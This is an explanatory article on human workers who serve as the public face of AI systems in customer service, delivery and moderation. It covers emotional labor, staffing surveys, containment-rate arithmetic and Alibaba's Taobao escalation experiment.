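# Humans as the Social Interface for AI Systems That Face the Public

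## What it means for people to be the public face of an AI system

In many services that serve the public, software now does the main work, or core task, while people deal with the customers. A language model answers a bank customer's question, a routing program picks a courier's next stop, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) takes down a post. The people who represent such a service to the public are its human interface. They explain, apologize, and take over exceptions, which are cases the AI system cannot finish or is not allowed to finish by itself. Handing an exception to a person is called an escalation, and the customer, the software or the worker may start it.

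The arrangement takes three forms, which differ in when a person appears and in how much that person can change.

Most chat and phone support runs on an AI system that answers what it can and passes the rest to employees. For example, a customer tells a shop's chat assistant that a parcel arrived empty. The assistant has no authority to give a refund when the tracking record shows a normal delivery, so after a few exchanges it transfers the customer to an employee. The employee can often fix the problem, but meets only customers whom the software could not help and who stayed long enough to reach a person.

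In delivery work, the AI system usually makes the decision, and a worker carries it out and explains it. An app puts one household last on a courier's route, and the courier arrives at the door with cold food. Drivers who follow a set route are in the same position, and so is a shop guard who must ask a shopper to leave because a camera system matched the shopper's face to a list. Each customer meets a person who did not make the decision and may not know the reason for it. Frontstage mediation work is the effort of carrying out an automated decision in front of the person it affects and managing the reaction.

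In driverless taxis and content moderation (the screening of what users post on a platform), people are further removed from the public. The AI system acts alone, and a person steps in remotely or on appeal. For example, when a taxi stops in front of a fallen branch, a worker in an office looks through its cameras and suggests a way around it. The passenger may never learn that anyone helped. When a program deletes a user's holiday photograph, a moderator looks at it only if the user appeals.

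### Emotional labor, front stage and invisible work

Sociologists had terms for most of this work decades before language models. Arlie Russell Hochschild coined "emotional labor" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors. The Conversation's *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong* quotes the definition as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. To count, a job must involve face-to-face or voice-to-voice contact with the public, require the worker to produce an emotional state in someone else, and give the employer some control over the worker's emotional conduct through training and supervision. The emotion need not be pleasant. An airline wanted its attendants to be nicer than is natural, and a collection agency wanted its staff to frighten debtors.

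Workers have two ways of meeting such demands, according to the summary by the book's publisher, the University of California Press. In surface acting, they manage only their outward expression. In deep acting, they try to bring about or suppress the feeling itself. A phone agent whose caller has just spent twenty minutes arguing with a voice assistant can put on a warm tone without feeling warm, or can work up some real sympathy by imagining those twenty minutes. Both approaches have drawbacks. Hochschild's flight attendants spoke of smiles that were on them but not of them, and those who kept a clear distance between themselves and the job were less prone to burnout but risked becoming estranged from themselves. Scambler, in *Sociological Theorists*, adds that the "feeling rules" that tell people what they ought to feel reflect the distribution of power in a society. This is relevant when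 a company writes the rules for an apology that a call center worker delivers.

Hochschild's concept of emotional labor, managing one's own feelings and their display as part of a paid job, does not fit all three forms equally well. A phone agent meets all of her conditions. Typed chat involves neither face nor voice, but it seems reasonable to count it because the worker still has to calm somebody down under supervision. A moderator who reviews an appeal meets nobody. That job may be very distressing, but the distress comes from the material and not from a customer, and Hochschild has objected to using the term so loosely that it loses its meaning.

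The sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self* offers a second vocabulary, drawn from the theater. It treats everyday encounters as performances that teams put on for audiences. In Thompson's (2016) summary of the book, people perform on a front stage and stop performing on a back stage. Teams keep secrets to protect the performance. Goffman observed that when a team member makes a mistake in front of the audience, the others often wait until the audience has gone to correct it. Teachers, for instance, expected the principal to support them against an angry parent at least until the parent had left.

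A support worker who tells a customer that the chat assistant gets this question wrong every day breaks the united front that Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* describes among teammates, and many employers would mind. The correction therefore has to happen out of the customer's sight. The comparison with a human team fails here, because the worker cannot take the software aside afterward. Somebody has to write the mistake down and send it to whoever maintains the system, who may work for another company. Goffman's book also separates holding the audience's attention from directing the performance, and points out that visible leaders are often figureheads. A courier at the door is in a similar position, with the customer's attention but no part in directing the performance.

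Some work goes unnoticed when it goes well. Anselm Strauss, who studied hospitals, used the term "articulation work" for the effort of fitting tasks together and getting them back on track when something unexpected happens. Susan Leigh Star, who wrote with Strauss on visible and invisible work, stressed that formal descriptions of a job tend to leave this effort out. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier that was supposed to guide them, and showed how much they had to work out for themselves what its instructions meant in their situation.

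Brown's *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs* describes research by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins on Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. Nurses had to find ways to relay the risk scores to doctors and fit the scores into the emergency department's routines, which the developers had not foreseen. Elish calls this repair work. In her account, it was skilled and essential, and patients did much better, but few people gave the nurses credit for it.

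### Shops and farms: people as infrastructure

Elish had earlier co-written one of the first close descriptions of the human work needed to fit such systems into ordinary workplaces. *AI in Context* (Mateescu and Elish, 2019), a study for the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, examined American grocery stores and family farms. It drew on 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in the winter and spring of 2018, among visitors to a farm machinery show in Kentucky and among unionized staff and managers in Los Angeles supermarkets.

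Mateescu and Elish's project began when one of them put a bunch of bananas on the scanner of a self-checkout machine, and the screen immediately showed the right code, weight and price. When the machine later stalled, an attendant came over to enter an override code, and the researcher remarked on how clever the machine was. The attendant laughed. She had seen the bananas from her workstation and typed in the code herself. Mateescu and Elish call people in her position "human infrastructure", meaning the people a system needs in order to work properly. They prefer the word "integrate" to "deploy", because "deploy" suggests dropping a technology into place, while "integrate" raises the question of what the technology has to fit into and who does the fitting.

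In the shops, cashiers were the public face of the self-checkout machines. Lisa, who had worked in groceries for 24 years, disliked supervising the side of the checkout area with six machines instead of four. Shoppers in trouble rarely asked for help and instead froze mid-transaction, so she had to watch their posture to know when to step in, while other customers came up to her with questions. A sales manager wanted the most experienced cashiers on the machines. Luis, another cashier, unjammed the cash dispensers, though this was not in his job description. Higher management set targets for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and one store was working toward 30%. Newer systems, which let customers scan goods as they walk the aisles, made the job harder because attendants lost their clear line of sight and the location signal was often too vague for them to find the customer who needed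 help.

Some of the researchers' findings contradicted the bleaker predictions. The number of cashiers in the United States had risen since self-checkout arrived. The researchers had also expected stores to hold attendants liable for thefts at the machines, but found that retailers had generally come to accept such losses as inevitable.

Farmers did a different kind of extra work. They rearranged barns to get better sensor readings, coped with poor rural internet, and learned to treat a field as a set of data. One Indiana farmer wished for more time outdoors but found time in the office more valuable. Farmers can test a new tool only about once a year, and the weather is different each time. But unlike grocery workers, who have almost no say, they choose whether to buy the tools. Farmers also don't face the public, so only the supermarket half of the study concerns a human interface.

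The study's findings may apply only partly to present systems. Its sample is small, and, as Mateescu and Elish point out, self-checkout does not use machine learning. They count as AI any computer system that does a task people have done or might do. The study is good evidence that people can quietly make a machine look competent, but no evidence of how common this is. Lisa's machines also failed openly, with a stuck screen and a stuck customer. When a language model gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, it does so in fluent sentences, and the customer says thank you and leaves with no visible sign that anything went wrong.

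### How many people remain

The best recent head counts are for customer service, and they come from Gartner, a consultancy that sells research and advice to managers. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 heads of customer service and support in October 2025 and found that 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. A survey of 275 leaders in July and August 2026 found almost the same share making reductions, 21%. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that organizations that had made cuts reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7% over 18 months.

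Together, those two numbers imply a loss of about 3.5% across the whole sample, assuming that the other organizations cut nobody because of AI and that every organization counts equally. Human agents are far from disappearing at that rate, but the figure leaves out slower reductions. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business. Among the 321 leaders surveyed in 2025, according to Gartner (2026), 63% were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. That is much higher than the 20% who said that AI had led them to cut, most likely because leaders attribute much of the shrinking to other causes, or to no cause. For the agents who stay, a more important figure from the same release is that 85% of leaders were adding tasks to the agent's job.

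Individual companies can differ greatly from the average. The software company Salesforce went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, and its chief executive credited AI agents, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. Klarna, a payments company, said in 2024 that its AI agent could do the work of 700 representatives, and it stopped hiring and laid people off. By 2025 it was recruiting customer service staff again, Customer Experience Dive reported. In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier cuts and another 11% planned to. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that attributed their cuts to AI will rehire by 2027, though it acknowledges that the wider economy contributed to most of the recent cuts.

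The respondents are all managers, who know how many people they employ, so their head counts deserve some trust. Their reasons for layoffs deserve less, since AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales. The managers did report disappointing results, though. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of organizations in the 2026 survey had got the return they expected from AI. Another reason for caution is that Gartner sells advice on redesigning the agent's job. The head counts also don't show whether customers got correct answers or how the remaining agents spend their time.

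### Three claims

A large human interface is therefore still in place, and the practical question for most customer service workers is how the job changes. Three claims about that change and its effect on everyone else need testing.

One concern is that the arrangement hides AI failures from oversight by managers, regulators and the public. The banana story shows how this could happen: the worker makes up for the machine's shortcoming, the customer is content, and the fault goes unnoticed. But customers can also complain to a person at the counter, and a service with no people in it might hide many more failures. Evidence is needed on whether the failures workers see reach anyone who can fix them.

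Some also argue that this arrangement shifts emotional labor onto workers. Showing this requires evidence that the emotional labor grew or became harder because software took over the core task. Finding support agents who soothe angry customers is not enough, because flight attendants were already doing a lot of emotional labor in 1983 without any AI.

The last claim is that the arrangement affects which errors get reported. A company hears about an error when a customer notices it, objects, and reaches a person who records it, and each of those steps can fail. An error that nobody reports or records is a silent error, and the only way to count silent errors is to check a sample of all the system's decisions, including the ones nobody complained about. A worker who expects to be blamed for a system's failures but has little control over the system, a position known as the moral crumple zone,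 may well prefer to fix a problem without recording it.

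## Which work is left to people, and why

Each of the three claims depends on which cases reach people and which the software finishes alone. A company could give an AI system any part of a support agent's job, such as the identity check, the search for an answer, the refund or the apology. The decision depends partly on what the software can do, but also on how much time and patience it takes to move a customer from software to a person, and on how easily the job can be divided.

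### Jobs that split easily and jobs that don't

Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks. Dividing the bundle saves money because the simple parts can go to cheaper labor or software, but then somebody has to pass on what has already happened. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this trade-off by treating each task as a rectangle, with the skill it takes as the height and the time it takes as the width. A worker who does several tasks costs the tasks' total height times their total width, because the firm pays for all of that worker's skill during every minute.

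Suppose checking a caller's identity and order takes 1 unit of skill and 5 minutes, and settling the dispute behind the call takes 2 units and 15 minutes. One worker who does both costs (1 + 2) × (5 + 15) = 60. Two specialists cost 1 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 35. The firm gains by splitting the job if the handover costs less than 25.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, a job has two tasks, and the AI can either help the worker with one or take it over. If the tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak. The AI takes over its task and the job narrows. People then lose work if demand is inelastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more of the service when it gets cheaper. If the tasks are hard to separate, the bundle is strong. The AI makes the worker better at the whole job, and the worker stays and keeps a larger share of the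 revenue. A list of the tasks AI can do therefore isn't enough to predict what happens to a job.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the person behind the desk, and employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

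Customer support is harder to split between AI and people because, although many questions are routine, nobody knows in advance which ones are. A customer may call about a wrong charge, and four minutes later it becomes clear that somebody else has been using the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialized model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying outright and to head off exchanges that could end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating this work from the routine work would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", at too high a cost.

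Garicano gives two more reasons why a bundle of tasks may stay together. First, doing one task can make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. An agent who has heard the whole story also knows better which remedy will satisfy the caller. Second, when work is shared, it is hard to tell who caused a bad result, so banks and regulators want a person who answers for all of it.

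The Hangzhou evidence is one manager's opinion, reported by an economist promoting a book on the same theme. Switching between software and an agent can also get easier. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can redraw jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context lost between one worker and the next. Software that gives the agent an accurate summary of the chat does this. Garicano accepts the point. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, he regards unbundling as the real threat to workers and expects that easier coordination could leave only "shells of jobs" that many people can do. The difficulty of switching also stops mattering once the software can settle the stolen account as well as the wrong charge. Models are improving so fast that the Hangzhou argument may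 not hold for long.

Other reasons for keeping people have little to do with the software's abilities. The assistant in the parcel example had no authority to give a refund, and a better model would not have changed that. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) separates jobs where the law or the consequences of an error require a responsible person from jobs where customers want one. Indian financial firms told the researchers that fewer people buy expensive insurance or take out large loans when an AI voice makes the call, though nobody has published audited figures.

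Price matters too, and in India the software's price advantage is smaller than one might expect. In the industry pricing guides that Ravindran and colleagues collected, a human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute and managed voice AI costs 4 to 9. They also cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 a case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, exceeding the cost of many offshore agents.

Fortune (2026) reported that call center employment in India and the Philippines has been rising, even though the Brookings Institution rated 86% of a customer service representative's tasks as highly automatable. Cheaper service may be drawing in more calls. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Fortune that some companies will keep human agents for the sake of their brand, and that a person can take in only so many cases, however much the software helps.

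### The share of contacts and the share of work

Once a company has divided the work between AI and people, it usually reports the result as a containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. This rate is a poor guide to how much work is left, because some contacts take longer than others. For example, a hypothetical support center receives 1,000 contacts, of which 800 are simple and take an agent 5 minutes each, and 200 are hard and take 15 minutes each. The company installs an AI system that finishes 700 of the simple contacts and 20 of the hard ones, a containment rate of 72%. People still handle 100 simple contacts, which take 500 minutes, and 180 hard ones, which take 2,700 minutes, so about 46% of the original 7,000 minutes of work is left.

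| | Before the AI system | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |
| Minutes of work | 7,000 | 3,200 (46%) |
| Hard cases among the contacts | 20% | 64% |
| Average time per contact | 7 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Upset callers among the contacts | 10% | 21% |
| Upset callers per working hour | 0.86 | 1.11 |

The containment rate is 72%, but the work has fallen by only 54%. A manager who confused the two would schedule about 33 hours of staff time for 53 hours of work, and the queue would grow every day. The agents would also appear slower, since their average contact now takes 63% longer, although nobody has slowed down.

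The last two rows assume that 5% of simple callers and 30% of hard callers are upset. People used to deal with 100 upset callers and now deal with 59, but out of far fewer contacts, so the share of callers who are upset doubles. The number of upset callers per working hour rises by only 29%, because hard contacts take longer and an agent handles 5.3 contacts an hour instead of 8.6. Over an eight-hour day, the agent meets about nine upset callers instead of seven. Anyone who wants to show that AI makes the job emotionally harder should say which measure they mean. Neither measure includes any anger caused by the failed conversation with the software. If that anger alone doubled the share of upset callers among those who reach a person, the agent would meet 2.2 upset callers an hour.

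Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, derives the general rule. The setting is different: the reviews of security, contracts and cost that large companies run before they buy or launch software. But the mathematics applies to any queue. Let *q* be the share of cases that go to people, *T* the time a case took before automation, *h* the average of *T*, and *e(T)* the chance that a case of that length goes to a person. The share of the original work that people keep is then

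*φ = q + Cov(T, e(T)) / h*

The covariance term is positive when longer cases are more likely to go to people, and zero when length makes no difference. In the invented center, a simple contact has a 12.5% chance of reaching an agent, and a hard one has a 90% chance. The average of *T* times *e(T)* is 0.8 × 5 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 15 × 0.9 = 3.2 minutes. Subtracting 7 × 0.28 = 1.96 leaves a covariance of 1.24 minutes. The share of work left to people is then 0.28 + 1.24/7 = 0.46, as in the table. So whenever the software is better at short cases than at long ones, people's share of the work is larger than their share of the cases.

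The formula uses each case's old length. Cases handed over by a machine may take longer than before, because the human agent has to read the chat and the customer has to explain the problem again. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that in an experiment at Alibaba, people made up for the AI's technical limits but needed extra time to do it. Two extra minutes per contact in the invented center would raise the remaining work from 46% to 54%. Canale gives a more extreme example. If 20% of cases each take twice the average time, they make up 40% of the work, and if they then take 50% longer, they fill 60% of the original hours.

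Canale also calculated how many people a company would need for reviews that had occupied 140, with the same cases going to the software each time. If exceptions take half as long as before and routine cases need only a light check, the company needs 44 people. If exceptions take 50% longer and the checks, corrections and upkeep are heavy, it needs 169. Canale chose all these inputs, so the results can't be used to estimate how often either outcome occurs. But they show that companies, journalists and regulators can't work out the savings from the containment rate alone.

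### Keeping skill in reserve

People who step in only when the software fails may lose the ability to do so. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that more reliable systems leave their operators less able to intervene when something goes wrong. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI outperforms its worker when it functions but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the task alone. The firm chooses how much work to route through the worker, and more practice lowers output today but preserves skill for later.

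A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why firms may underinvest in workers' skills. Suppose an AI gets 90% of cases right but is down a tenth of the time. During outages, a worker who gets 70% right takes over, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%, of all cases are handled correctly. If the worker loses practice and drops to 50%, the total falls only to 86%, which a manager could easily miss. Customers who call during an outage will notice, because half of their cases now go wrong.

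Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers can't leave should give the most practice to its least skilled people, who have the most to gain from it. If workers can move to a rival, the firm may do better to favor the most skilled of those who are less skilled than the AI, because they care most about jobs that build their skills. More reliable software doesn't always reduce practice, since people learn best beside a system that mostly works and sometimes fails. These results come from a model in which firms can't compete on pay, and Singh and colleagues don't test them on data. They name contact centers as one setting where the problem arises.

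The evidence for such skill loss is weaker than its reputation suggests. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the best-known case, a study of 19 experienced endoscopists. After their clinics began using AI routinely, the share of colonoscopies without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two other measures of detection had not fallen significantly. Research on pilots offers firmer support. Automation left their manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to work out what was wrong and decide what to do next. By contrast, two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem solving.

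None of that evidence comes from customer service, where the danger probably takes a different form. Pilots lose practice when the autopilot flies, but support agents working behind an AI system get hard cases all day and may become very good at them. New agents lose out, because 700 of the 800 simple contacts they used to learn on in the invented center are gone. Ravindran and colleagues describe the same problem in India, where junior workers got their start through routine tasks. Even skilled agents would be too few if the AI system went down for a day, because 7,000 minutes of work would arrive for a staff sized to handle 3,200.

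### What happens to pay

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that whether the work left to people pays better depends on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do what remains, so employment grows and wages fall. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost their filing and arithmetic and kept the problem solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their wages rose 39% and their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost their pricing and tracking calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13% and their employment rose 175%.

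*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) finds the same pattern more widely, across 303 occupations over the same period. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%.

Under this theory, when AI takes over the routine part of a job as the human interface, the work left to people can become more skilled or less. A phone agent who no longer handles the simple contacts resembles the accounting clerk, and the theory predicts a smaller, better-paid workforce. A courier whose app now chooses the route looks more like the inventory clerk, because the job has lost the part that took local knowledge and now consists of driving, carrying and dealing with people at the door.

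Autor and Thompson count a task as expert if its written description uses rare, specialized words, and they give greeting customers as an example of a task that almost anybody can do. Calming a furious customer is hard, but a job description would use everyday words for it, so it would probably score low on their measure. If employers judge expertise the same way, human agents could take on more difficult conversations without being paid more.

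Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, are more hopeful about the people who are good at this work. They estimated how workers' skills differ from task to task and projected what happens as language models take over information processing. In their projection, office workers who specialized in handling information leave those jobs and lose pay, while those who are good with customers stay and gain because they spend more of the day on what they do best. The projection holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out how a large supply of cheap service might affect prices and wages.

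Pay also doesn't reflect all of the change. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that AI can make work more intense without changing the hourly wage or paid hours. Payroll records would not show that the agent in the invented center now takes hard cases for most of the day.

### Klarna's return to people

The payments company Klarna cut its support staff, then changed how it divided work between people and AI and began to hire again. Ravindran and colleagues describe the case using company announcements and press reports. In February 2024, Klarna said that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, most of its chat volume. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the drive to cut costs had gone too far and had produced "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting remote agents on flexible hours for disputes,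 complicated cases, and any customer who wanted a person, while the AI system continued to handle routine conversations.

Ravindran and colleagues conclude that de-escalation, empathy and conversations about several problems at once are the part of the job that fails if a company automates too fast. That may be right, but Klarna has published nothing that would distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. The company may have counted conversations when it should have counted minutes. Its 2024 model may also have been too weak, in which case a 2026 model might handle the same contacts better. Klarna is not the only company to have made this mistake, since Commonwealth Bank of Australia also withdrew planned cuts to its phone staff in 2025.

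Klarna's change of course was also only a partial reversal. The company left the routine chats to the software and hired people to work as needed on hard contacts and with callers who ask for a person. These agents bear some of the risk of a wrong forecast, because they get fewer hours when fewer cases come through.

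## What happens when a failed AI conversation is handed to a person

The agents Klarna hired back often meet customers its software has already tried to help. How much they can still help depends on what happened before the handover. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Researchers tracked 680,676 support chats there in August 2024, a few months after the company began letting a language model talk to customers directly.

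### The steps of a handover

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reproduces a chat in which a customer had paid 653 yuan and got back only 598. The AI system apologized, looked at a screenshot of the refund, and said that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer protested that the package was still unopened, and a worker took over. The worker checked the order number, the customer stated the price again, and the worker then found and refunded a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request. The customer thanked the worker.

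A Taobao chat can pass through two automated systems before it reaches a worker. A simple rule-based chatbot first tries to deal with every contact. If it fails, the platform checks whether the problem is standard enough for the AI system. In August 2024 only 5.8% of chats qualified, and the rest went straight to people. For the chats that qualified, the AI system worked out the likely problem from the order record, asked questions, and followed the same decision trees that human workers use.

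Two programs monitored each of these chats, and either could trigger an escalation. One checked the customer's wording for signs of frustration, including doubts about who or what was answering. The other checked whether the subject had changed to something the AI system couldn't handle. The worker assigned to supervise the chat could also trigger an escalation, and could follow the chat on a screen and step in at any time, although the average worker had about three chats open at once. In many other services, the customer starts the escalation by asking for a person.

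Taobao's workers can already follow the chat when they take over, and a side panel shows them the customer's orders and earlier contacts, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on the same platform. The customer in the refund chat still had to repeat the price. A phone agent who receives a one-line summary, or nothing, will have to ask for much more.

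Taobao's customers also had a worker assigned to them from the start. Elsewhere, a customer whom the software has failed usually joins a queue. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, give the condition under which one worker can keep up with such a queue. Suppose one contact arrives in each time slot. Let *λₖ* be the share of contacts of type *k*, *pₖ* the AI's best chance of solving that type, and 1/*μₖ* the average number of slots a person needs for it. The worker can keep up only if

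*Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ)/μₖ ≤ 1*

For example, suppose all contacts are of one type and arrive every 10 minutes, the AI fails on 40% of them, and the worker needs 15 minutes, or 1.5 slots, for each failure. The sum is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so the worker is busy 60% of the time. If the failed attempt makes each case take 50% longer, the sum rises to 0.9. If the AI also fails on half of the contacts, the sum reaches 1.125, and the queue grows as long as contacts keep coming. In the model nobody gives up waiting, but real customers do, which shortens the queue without solving their problems.

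Many customers expect this and try to avoid the software altogether. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent service contact. Between 34% and 42% of those who used a chatbot said it solved their problem, compared with 79% to 87% of those who dealt with a person. But more than three quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a live agent.

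Kagan and his co-authors then ran experiments in which participants had to sit through the waits they chose. For example, the choice might be between a 10-minute wait for a person and a chatbot that takes 2 minutes but fails half the time, after which the 10-minute wait begins. The chatbot option takes 7 minutes on average, so anyone who only wanted to save time would choose it. Participants chose the chatbot option less often than this reasoning predicts, even when the options weren't labeled as human or machine. They disliked the uncertainty and being transferred. When the waits were long, knowing that the first stage was a chatbot put them off further.

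This suggests that part of the resistance to chatbots is resistance to the handover, which a company can improve without a better model. If customers whom the chatbot had failed waited only 4 minutes for a person, the worst case in the example would be 6 minutes, and the chatbot would always be the faster choice. Kagan and colleagues recommend giving these customers priority. Showing customers the average total wait also raised use of the chatbot. Having the chatbot admit when it could not handle a request raised use too, but only when waits were short.

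### What Alibaba's experiment found

Alibaba randomly assigned 647 remote gig workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the AI system on the standard chats and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before, so that lasting differences between workers would not distort the outcome.

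The researchers measured quality by customer ratings and by retrials, meaning cases in which the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Customers rated 17% of chats, with an average of 3.57 on a scale of one to five. Retrials followed 43% of all chats. People handled nearly all the chats, so human service was not a flawless standard for the AI system to meet.

In the standard chats, the AI system cut the average duration by 16.8%, and ratings fell by 0.412 points. Retrials, in which customers came back with the same problem, rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about five points. In an hourly rather than daily analysis, the rise was 2.5 points and significant. It therefore seems more likely that the AI system slightly increased retrials than that it had no effect on them.

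The researchers then sorted the standard chats by how they ended. The paper reports differences in log duration as percentages, which is a close approximation only for small differences, so the table also shows the converted figures. For example, a difference of 0.408 means a chat took *e*^0.408 = 1.50 times as long.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Retrials (percentage points) | Rating (points of five) |
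|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the problem went beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| Emotional escalation: the software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Escalation started by the worker | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.858 |

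In technical escalations, the worker needed more time, but customers were as satisfied as those served by a person throughout and no more likely to come back. In emotional escalations, all three measures were worse. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell less, and customers may even have come back less often. The AI system finished the remaining 35% of chats alone, in about half the time a person would have taken. Those customers were no more likely to come back, but they rated the chats almost as low as the emotional escalations.

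A containment rate of 35% is low for a system that received only the chats Alibaba considered standard. Of the chats it finished alone, 73% were about payments and only 3% were about after-sales problems such as returns, which made up 47% of Taobao's chats in the same period. A 2026 model would probably run into fewer technical limits than this early one, but it is harder to guess whether customers would like it better.

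### How far the four results can be trusted

Unlike the overall results, the four results in the table are not based on random assignment, because the researchers could not randomly assign customers to become angry. Instead, they paired each chat in the AI group with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start, matching on twelve characteristics, such as the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

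Matching on the first message can't account for what came later. The emotional escalations are, by definition, chats in which the customer became upset or suspicious. The matched chats began in a similar tone, but many of those customers presumably stayed calm. Some customers have problems that would annoy them whoever answered, so some of the 0.928-point gap would have appeared even if the AI system had done nothing wrong. The rating result is also based on only 446 rated chats across both groups.

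The same bias makes the finding for technical escalations more impressive. These chats took an unexpected turn, so they were probably harder than the chats they were compared with, yet workers still matched the usual quality. Part of the extra time may be due to the harder problems rather than to the AI system wasting time.

Customers rated the chats with no escalation 0.858 points lower than the matched chats, even though neither the software nor the worker had seen any sign of trouble. Because retrials were no higher than in the matched chats, the researchers suggest that customers disliked the AI system's style. Some customers may also have given up without complaining or coming back, which would shorten the chat and leave no sign of failure other than a low rating.

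Multiplying each rating change in the table by the share of chats it applies to gives a total fall in ratings of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomized comparison. Chats that were never escalated to a person account for about two thirds of this fall, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth.

### Why workers did less for angry customers

After taking over an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations. They also replied slightly more slowly. A second language model scored the transcripts, and people checked a sample of the scores. Workers asked angry customers fewer useful questions and offered them less specific solutions. They took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 58% of the technical ones. Their empathy scores were about the same in both.

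The paper's explanation is learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when people believe nothing they do will help. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around, so they put in less effort. Taobao's workers might reasonably reach that conclusion after a few such chats.

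Pay is another possible reason. For chats that went to people from the start, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay per chat by a quality bonus. For standard chats, it paid by volume alone. A worker who spent an extra ten minutes winning back an angry customer earned nothing more for it and had less time for other chats. Pay can't be the only reason, because the same rule applied to technical escalations, where workers tried harder. But it would strengthen any tendency to give up on cases that look hopeless, and it is easier to change than workers' expectations. Workers' motives can't be determined from the logs and transcripts alone.

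Timing probably matters too. The frustration alarm tended to go off late in a chat, when the customer was already very unhappy. Technical escalations and those started by workers came much earlier, when customers were only mildly annoyed, and workers put about the same effort into both kinds. The researchers conclude that the timing of the handoff matters more than whether a worker or the software decides on it.

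That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Ratings still fell by half a point when workers stepped in early, but didn't fall in technical escalations, although the timing and effort were similar. Something besides timing must explain the difference, perhaps that workers often stepped in because they noticed a customer getting irritated. An alarm that responds to anger can't go off until the anger shows, so late handovers and angry customers occur together in the data. To separate the two, Alibaba would have to randomly vary the alarm's sensitivity. A more sensitive alarm would catch more customers early, but it would also hand over many chats that the AI system would have finished.

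### The chats the AI system did not touch

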